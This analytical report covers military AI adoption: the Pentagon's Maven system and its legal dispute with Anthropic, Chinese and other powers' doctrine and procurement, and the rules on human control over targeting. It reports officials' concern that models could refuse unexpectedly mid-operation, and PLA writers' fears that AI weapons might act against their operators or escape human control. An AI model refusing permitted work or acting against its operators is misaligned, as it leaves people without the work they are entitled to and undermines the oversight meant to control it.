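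Most people in the department encounter AI through GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools, which offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to a Nextgov headline displayed beside Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). That is about 17 times Maven's number, but user numbers don't measure how much the Pentagon depends on any one supplier. If one of the three companies withdrew, the portal would still have two others, whereas Maven's language model functions had only one supplier, Anthropic, in early 2026.

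### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would supply Anthropic's language model, Claude, on those networks, and Claude later powered Maven's language functions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

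In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. The company doubted the reliability of AI in weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also raised concerns about forms of surveillance that AI makes possible and existing law does not address. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

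The Pentagon objected to a private company holding a veto over military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the two sides disagreed more about who sets the limits than about any announced plan. Emil Michael declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Such a call would take longer than the 90 seconds he has cited for a missile launch. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

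On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

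The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's hostility in the press and an Anthropic executive's remark questioning Claude's use in one operation. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

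Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
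| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Central reason | Officials retaliated against the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude's design |

Part of the disagreement concerns how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that the company might build its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and that the government had not explained why the tests would miss such a change. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas took the danger more seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of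 Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

Lin's objection is strong against the claim of remote sabotage. It is weaker against the concern about design, because testers can find a refusal only if they think of the situation that triggers it. But this problem applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

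The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and exclude it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

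### Why Claude was hard to replace

The dispute is the nearest thing to a public test of what happens when the Pentagon tries to withdraw an AI system it relies on. CSIS quotes Michael as explaining that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor". Other companies had capable models, but he could not simply switch one on because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their models on classified networks. When CSIS published its account, it was unclear which of these models, if any, would run in Maven.

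The government's conduct supports Michael's account. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk and in the same statement required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help. The war with Iran began the day after their announcements, and CSIS cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven during the war.

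The 180 days ran out on 1 September, but Huamani's report indicates that the removal was still going on in late September. The delay is ambiguous evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, because officials may have been waiting for the courts as well as for the engineers. Lin's order of 26 March had blocked the government's measures, though it expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The episode shows that replacing the model takes months, but no one has shown which tasks, if any, would have failed if Claude had suddenly become unavailable.

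### Whether Maven is infrastructure

Claude is only one component of Maven, which can continue without it. Maven clearly meets one of the four conditions for infrastructure, use across the organisation, since Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) found it in every combatant command. Permanent funding has been ordered but not confirmed.

There is little evidence on alternatives to Maven. Stanley says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, and on another occasion he described targeting work that used to require eight or nine systems. He does not name the systems in either account or say whether the Pentagon has switched them off. If they still run, units could go back to them.

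A long Maven outage would likely cause disruption, but there is no public record of one. Staff now go from finding a target to ordering a strike in one program. Without it, they would again have to move data between several programs by hand. How much this would slow them depends on whether they still have the people, old software and practice to work that way.

Maven is therefore close to being infrastructure for the American military, but its role in CJADC2 is much less settled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. According to CSIS's summary of the report, the auditors also found that the services were duplicating one another's work, that rules restricted data sharing, and that few people knew the lessons of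 earlier experiments. Eleven months later, Feinberg's memo asked for a plan with "clear accountability for results". Such a plan would address part of the criticism, but the memo is not evidence that the problems have been fixed.

If the Pentagon builds CJADC2 around Maven, leaving Palantir will become harder. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main command platform would lock the company in "for a decade". The official called it "a big deal" to move from software that gives people a shared picture to software through which they command. The Marine Corps calls Maven a government-owned platform and says that the department owns the data in it. Owning the data would make it easier to change supplier, but units would still need to rebuild their workflows and retrain their staff. Palantir says its software works with many different language models, which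 helps a customer who wants to replace Claude but not one who wants to replace Palantir.

Outsiders also have less information to judge all this than they did a year ago. When DefenseScoop asked how the handover from the NGA would work, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security. The former official found this hard to accept because the department was publishing videos of its strikes. In November, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America dates the notice of the change to the 13th. The office's redesigned website lists only its two most senior officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme, and the Pentagon would not say who did.

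## Doctrine and procurement in China, Russia, Europe and India

Researchers who study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, rarely have the kind of lawsuits and leaks that brought many of the American documents to light. They work mostly from the PLA's own newspapers, academic journals, textbooks and notices inviting companies to bid for contracts. A newspaper gives the official line, a journal article reflects its authors' research, and a notice records what one unit wanted to buy, but none of these is a list of equipment in service. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

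### Intelligentized warfare and the "command brain"

In 2020 China's leader, Xi Jinping, summed up the PLA's modernisation as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, explains the three terms. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries. Informatization connects the weapons and turns what they record into usable data. Intelligentization adds AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. The PLA's goals for 2027 call for pursuing informatization and intelligentization in parallel, according to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026).

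Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how China's National Defense University made it the dominant model of future conflict in its textbook *Science of Military Strategy 2020*. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA hopes to win such a war by paralysing the enemy's sensors, communications and command posts, and wants AI to help find the weak points.

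The PLA's interest in command software is much older than the slogan. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, traces it to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. The early systems worked, but the services could share little information, so the PLA had to introduce a common platform in the 2000s. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go, which started a debate in the PLA about whether AI could also transform command.

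Nouwens calls the distant goal of that debate a "command brain", an AI system for commanding and controlling a battle. PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development after today's uncrewed systems. Simulations are supposed to train officers who have never fought and generate data for the future command brain. This approach is limited because simulated battles contain only what their designers thought to include.

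Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found a more detailed plan among some 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, printed in 2023. It has three phases:

1. Commanders consult a language model while they plan, for instance by asking it about similar wars in history.
2. The model writes reconnaissance plans, firing plans and whole operational plans from the commander's guidance.
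3. AI runs the process from planning through combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

In terms of the six steps, the machine takes over proposing in the second phase and choosing in the third.

Wang and colleagues quote two officers of an air defence brigade who have a narrower idea, similar to the way a delivery app assigns orders to couriers. The force would publish a running list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign each strike and coordinate the firing. The software would choose the weapon, but the idea leaves open whether a person or another program would put the targets on the list.

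Speed is one motive for this, and distrust of the PLA's own officers is another. Since 2015 Chinese leaders have complained of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Kania warns against dismissing the progress made since then through more realistic training. Nouwens suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership may also turn to AI command as a safeguard against disloyalty.

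### What PLA units asked companies to build

The most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants comes from procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues analysed for CSET, the Georgetown centre that also produced the Maven study. The PLA posted the notices publicly between January 2023 and December 2024, largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related notices, which the model translated. They then read a large share of them, picked out those on command, communications, cyber operations, reconnaissance and targeting, and consulted the Chinese originals.

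The figure of 9,000 is based on a broad definition of "AI-related" that also covers driverless vehicles, virtual reality, factory robots and data labelling. Probasco and colleagues give no count for each military task because many notices are vague or cover several tasks.

For command, the PLA wanted software to gather news, social media and business data and predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. In at least one notice, it asked for help planning an operational commander's response to "major international and domestic events". In another, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

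Many of the reconnaissance requests concerned the sea, where the PLA worries about American submarines. Units asked for programs to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, and for maps of the temperature, salinity and background noise that affect how sound travels underwater. Others wanted to learn the normal pattern of shipping so they could spot unusual movements. Units also sought software to track satellites and detect changes in their orbits.

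American doctrine divides targeting into finding an object, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, selecting a weapon and the timing, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were for assessing damage. The PLA was therefore mainly seeking machines that sense and interpret, which fall far short of a system that could command forces.

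In some of its cyber requests, the PLA went somewhat further and asked for software that takes defensive action by itself when it discovers a vulnerability. One notice described an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems, trace their origin and offer operators templates for a response. Much of what units wanted was routine, such as detecting intrusions and displaying network traffic so that staff could spot anomalies. Probasco and colleagues are not sure that all of these products would use AI. Chinese state-linked hackers have broken into American infrastructure, but that does not show that any of the requested software exists.

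A request shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product and specified it, but not whether a company delivered it, whether it worked or whether a unit kept it. Probasco and colleagues say that they cannot measure adoption or performance. Most of the requests offered small sums and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments whose failure the buyers could tolerate. None was for a major weapons system. The collection contains no classified documents, so it may also leave out the PLA's most serious projects.

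Translation adds some uncertainty, because the Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also mean an object a sensor is meant to detect. An "algorithm" for tracking satellites may also be ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. The researchers usually included such doubtful cases. Outsiders can't easily check their judgement, because the notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

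There is much less evidence of finished systems. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals, along with press reports and officers' statements. They found units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since an army has less reason to hide a supply program than a targeting program.

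Demonstrations fall in between. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that a single operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. Kania lists command systems that the state-owned company CETC displayed at air shows, including one that it advertised in 2018 as "learning independently". She also describes War Skull, a wargame-playing AI from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that has reportedly moved into operational use. Chinese researchers have also tested AI in battalion command. An air show or television report can establish that a prototype exists, but the drones shown do not face jamming or enemy fire.

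### Doubts in Chinese military writing

PLA authors know about many of these problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, reports worries about untrustworthy AI, vulnerable networks, poor sensors and weak testing. Many of the Chinese writers thought the PLA was behind the US military.

Data is the most basic difficulty. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few recordings of real combat to train models on. Takagi adds that reconnaissance and intercepted messages produce plenty of data, but it is unlabelled, and the enemy will have faked some of it. PLA researchers propose collecting more data, generating artificial data and using models that need fewer examples. All three may help with recognising ships, but they are less promising for predicting how an enemy commander will behave in a war unlike any on record.

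Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors also worry about reliability, including AI hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, and machine errors so unlike human ones that a user would not think to look for them. Another concern is the "information cocoon", in which software that learns what a commander pays attention to may show more and more of the same, until the commander no longer sees other explanations. Two authors expected AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, describe a fear that repeated or unexplained errors would destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and eventually undermine the commander's authority.

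Political control can distort the reports that military planning programs use, a problem Chinese authors don't discuss openly. Xi has removed five of the six officers he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that such purges teach officers to report what their superiors want to hear. A planning program that takes in false readiness reports will produce plans that overestimate what units can do. Programs that work from sonar or satellite images are much less exposed to this problem because their input doesn't come from officers' reports.

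Lim searched *PLA Daily* for any sign that the armed forces recognise this. The newspaper printed about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, and its mentions of fabricated data rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. None of the articles connected officers' fear of the purges with the data that military AI would use. Lim accepts that this omission may only reflect limits on what an official newspaper can print. The leadership evidently knows about false reporting in general, since new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

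Researchers disagree about whether the PLA overlooks the danger of escalation. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation, or to AI escaping human control, in the literature they reviewed. Takagi, however, found warnings in *PLA Daily* that military operations could move too fast for political leaders and that uncrewed weapons might act against their operators' intentions. Yuan cites Chinese analysts who fear that AI will shorten decision times in a nuclear crisis. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the researchers read different writers. Military theorists and nuclear specialists have more reason to discuss crisis diplomacy than engineers writing about target recognition. It would still be a weakness if the engineers design the systems without hearing from the other two groups.

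### Chinese lessons from the Iran war

Chinese analysts could observe the United States using AI on a large scale in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that in April 2026 a commentator in *PLA Daily* called it the first war to integrate AI into the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence to assessing the results, and urged the PLA to speed up its own adoption.

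*What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion piece by retired US Army officer Tye Graham, cites Kuang Lasheng of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Kuang attributes the speed of American targeting to years of spying, technical collection and rehearsal, which supplied the AI with data. He warns that even powerful algorithms produce little of value without such preparation. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology focused on Maven and concluded that AI should support every stage of an attack. Writers at China's National Defense University added data centres to the list of worthwhile targets, along with ports, pipelines and power stations.

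These articles reveal more about the PLA than about Maven. The writers presumably had no inside access to the American system, so their praise is not independent evidence that it worked well. Graham notes that most of them found support for ideas they already held, and that nothing they wrote proves a change in Chinese doctrine or procurement.

The Chinese government took a more cautious line in public. On 11 March, after a question about the Pentagon's dispute with American technology companies, the defence ministry warned against relying on AI for lethal decisions and said that AI must remain under human control. Morris and colleagues call this hypocritical, given the PLA's enthusiasm for the same technology. The charge is only partly fair, because a military can want much faster analysis and still insist that a person approve each strike, which is roughly what the Pentagon says about Maven.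 But Beijing gave up nothing by making the statement, which also embarrassed a rival.

### The claim that China wants machines to decide

Lim's analysis of *PLA Daily* is the most direct test of the common claim that China, unlike Western countries, wants to take people out of military decisions. He searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. He found 45 articles with such phrases in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The usual argument in these articles is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

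Most of the increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI. Over the same period, articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those that connect AI with command roughly tripled. Still, defence of the commander's role kept pace with the growing interest in AI, which is hard to reconcile with a leadership preparing its officers to be replaced. Lim relied on keywords and did not classify the articles by hand, so the figures measure how often a phrase appears, not how sincerely the writers mean it. He also points out that officers who defend the commander's role are defending their own standing.

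Other texts do describe machines in charge. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an article by the military author Chai Shan, who expects groups of uncrewed aircraft to fight under AI "decision-making and management systems". The Washington Times called the article an internal report, but the PLA's newspaper had published it the previous September. Some of the writers Takagi read expect AI to surpass most commanders, and one argument is that eventually only AI will be able to defeat AI. Other writers in the PLA newspaper insist that humans will remain decisive for the foreseeable future.

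The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Chai is writing about how aircraft fight, while *PLA Daily*'s usual formula is about who commands and bears responsibility. A commander could set the mission and keep final authority while software chose every target. According to Lim, the newspaper describes commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the power to intervene, which would put them on the loop. Kania thinks the PLA has been more pragmatic than Western militaries and less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

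The Chinese texts therefore support only a limited version of the claim, that some PLA authors want or expect people to be out of the loop in parts of fast combat between machines. Many American officials expect much the same of missile defence. How much authority the PLA would give its software in a war is a separate question that can't be answered from either side's newspapers.

### Russia

Russia has been at war for years, but the public evidence about its military AI is weaker than the evidence about China's. Its airborne forces have used an automated command system called Andromeda-D since the 2010s, and a national defence management centre in Moscow, opened in 2014, collects reports from across the armed forces. These systems mainly pass on positions, reports and orders, which doesn't require AI, and their use doesn't show that software proposes or makes decisions.

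Claims about Russia's military AI rest largely on announcements. The defence ministry said in 2022 that it had created an AI department, and Russian manufacturers advertise drones that recognise targets by themselves. A video of a successful strike cannot show whether the drone or a person found the target. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that people still flew most drones in the Russia-Ukraine war by hand and that the drones did not coordinate. This description covers both sides and is evidence against Russia fielding drone swarms that plan their own attacks, though it does not rule out automatic guidance in the last seconds of flight.

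### NATO, Britain and France

NATO's procurement agency concluded a deal with Palantir on 25 March 2025 for a finished product, a version of the American decision support system Maven. It was bought for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months from defining the requirement, but did not publish the price. The purchase does not mean that every member's national forces use the software, and a headquarters may own such a platform for some time before its staff depend on it.

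Britain plans to build a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across its services. In 2025 the government announced more than £1 billion for this and related work and set 2027 as the target date. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The example does not specify which steps a person would approve. In September 2025 the defence ministry also announced a partnership with Palantir. The company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two sides were to look for joint opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years.

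France has put more emphasis on independence from foreign suppliers. In 2024 it created a defence ministry agency for AI (AMIAD), with a budget of about €300 million a year, to develop tools for the armed forces. The ministry also ordered a supercomputer reserved for classified data, which could ease a shortage of secure computing power that the Pentagon also faces. These investments give little indication of which decisions French officers have delegated to AI.

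NATO got its software quickly but now shares the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. France keeps more control over its supply but risks getting weaker tools or getting them later. Britain is building a national network while working with Palantir, so its independence will depend on how much of the network runs on Palantir's software.

### India

India's Akashteer has the clearest wartime record of the systems in this comparison, though most of that record comes from the government. State-owned Bharat Electronics builds the network for the army under a March 2023 contract worth 19.8 billion rupees, about $240 million at the time. Akashteer merges data from radars and other sensors into one picture of the sky and sends it to air defence units. Frontline units can now see which aircraft are friendly, so commanders can give them the authority to fire.

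That last feature is delegation from senior officers to junior ones, which is easily confused with delegation to a machine. The software senses, interprets and passes on information, while soldiers in the unit decide whether to engage. Indian officials generally call the system "automated", and media reports that describe it as AI seldom explain which part learns from data.

After four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian government said that Akashteer had intercepted and neutralised every incoming projectile. The claim cannot be true of India's air defences as a whole, because a military spokeswoman had acknowledged during the fighting that several air bases had suffered limited damage. The government may have meant only the projectiles that Akashteer's own units engaged. Either way, Akashteer was in service and under attack, and there is no public record of the same for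 a Chinese command brain.

### The powers compared

The table lists the delegation that public evidence supports. Secret systems may go further.

| Power | Function | Degree of delegation | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Reconnaissance and targeting | Sensing and interpreting requested | Good on aims, poor on results |
| China | Command | Prediction and planning help requested; official press reserves the final decision for commanders | Good on aims; only displays and reports of prototypes |
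| China | Cyber defence | Detection and some automatic responses requested | Fair on aims; use of AI often unclear |
| Russia | Command and reconnaissance | Software passes on reports and orders; people fly most drones | Poor; mostly official claims |
| NATO | Command and intelligence | Decision support, with a person deciding | Good on the purchase, poor on use |
| Britain | Targeting | Automatic links between sensors and weapons planned; human approvals unclear | Good on plans, none on results |
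| France | Several | Unclear | Good on the agency and budget, poor on use |
| India | Air defence | Sensing, interpreting and passing on data; soldiers decide to fire | Good on service, poor on performance |

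## Written rules on which decisions stay with people

Laws, directives and treaties show what a government permits its forces to delegate, but not what operators do. They also cover the four functions unevenly. Autonomous weapons have detailed military rules and civil air traffic control has strict safety law, but software that recommends targets or defends a network is much less regulated.

### Directive 3000.09

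The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

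*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American officials have defended the flexibility by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by setting an area and a time limit beforehand. Either approach can comply, which is why Horowitz could say that the United States has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

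Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The driverless vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story, which took an unapproved detour when its message didn't get through, would break this rule if it were a weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment restarts the approval process.

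Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot come close to fitting this exemption, at least when they fire at missiles. Golden Dome fits less well, because the exemption refers to defending installations and platforms with people on them, and a whole country may not count as either. An orbital interceptor that no human could stop from firing would fail the supervision condition in any case, so it would need senior approval, but the directive would not forbid it.

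The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI measures in the 2026 defence act.

In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The 2023 text was still the latest version when Liang described the order that summer.

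### Software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, mines, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover a reconnaissance drone that flies itself or software that recommends targets.

The directive requires two rounds of senior approval for a drone that recognises a truck and attacks it, but none for software that recognises the same truck in satellite imagery, puts it on a list and suggests a weapon. With the software, an officer might approve the suggestion after a few seconds, and a pilot would then drop a guided bomb. The machine senses, interprets and proposes in both cases, and the software may influence thousands of strikes.

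The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles do cover such software. They require, for instance, that AI have well-defined uses and that staff understand how it works. But they are general commitments and do not set up anything equivalent to the senior review.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a U.S. House proposal would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons. A Senate bill, S. 4682, would instead extend a requirement for human judgment from autonomous weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon develops, buys or operates.

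The Senate bill's broad wording leaves no obvious gap, but it would treat a program that schedules repairs like one that nominates people for attack. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should write rules for particular types of system and never for "AI" in general, and they discuss decision support separately from weapons. Their approach supports the House version. The main danger with a weapon is what it does after launch, while a program that makes recommendations causes harm through the people who trust it. Rules for such programs therefore need to cover workload and evidence as well as reliability.

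### What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict applies whichever kind of system a force uses. Its main text on attacks is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of the same duties as customary law. Three principles matter most:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects.
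- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a lawful one.

Machine advice affects each principle differently. For distinction, a program may identify an object as a rocket launcher with 95 percent confidence. The law doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and under the protocol attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. At the US Army's planning figure of 1,500 targets a day, software that was right 95 percent of the time would still misidentify 75 a day. Commanders can hardly judge how much doubt remains without knowing the error rate, which also gives them a reason to check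 the software's results.

Proportionality is harder to delegate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A machine that labels a strike "proportionate" is therefore applying a weighting that someone chose, probably a developer.

The word "feasible" connects precautions to the argument from speed. Lawyers usually take it to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's officer with 20 seconds before impact can feasibly do very little. A staff that gives each target 18 seconds to meet a daily quota it set itself has a much weaker claim that nothing more was feasible.

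Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard can protect an officer who relied in good faith on a program with a good record, but it can also count against an officer if nobody opened a recent picture in their own system that showed a playground. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake based on bad software may leave no individual criminally liable, although the state can still be responsible.

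Commanders are also responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A program is not a subordinate for this purpose, because it cannot commit a crime or be punished. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three different policy formulas on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. An officer in a coalition may therefore work with allies who follow different approval procedures but have the same legal duties.

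### The September hearing and the defence bill

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The commentary distinguishes what a system can do from the procedures for using it, and Cooper's statement does not specify those procedures.

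Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper could still be telling the truth, because a hurried approval counts as an approval. Approval works as control only if the approver has time and some evidence that does not come from the program making the proposal.

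The most detailed legislative response came before the hearing, in June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to Liang, systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow adoption.

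The records may be the most useful part, because an investigator could use them to compare what a machine proposed with what the approver looked at, and for how long. But the requirements Liang lists include no minimum review time and no limit on how many targets one person may approve, so they only partly address the witnesses' objection. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against a real opponent, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

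The House Armed Services Committee's own draft included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Liang describes the House approach as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. It was still a bill on that date. The June drafts show what the two committees wanted and do not bind the Pentagon.

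### Geneva and the summits

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

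*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that openly favours a treaty, describes how the draft text changed during the last night of negotiations. A majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m., the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both elements. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

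Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It does give the experts a drafting task and a deadline, but any member can block the result again in 2028, and the text sets no binding limits in the meantime.

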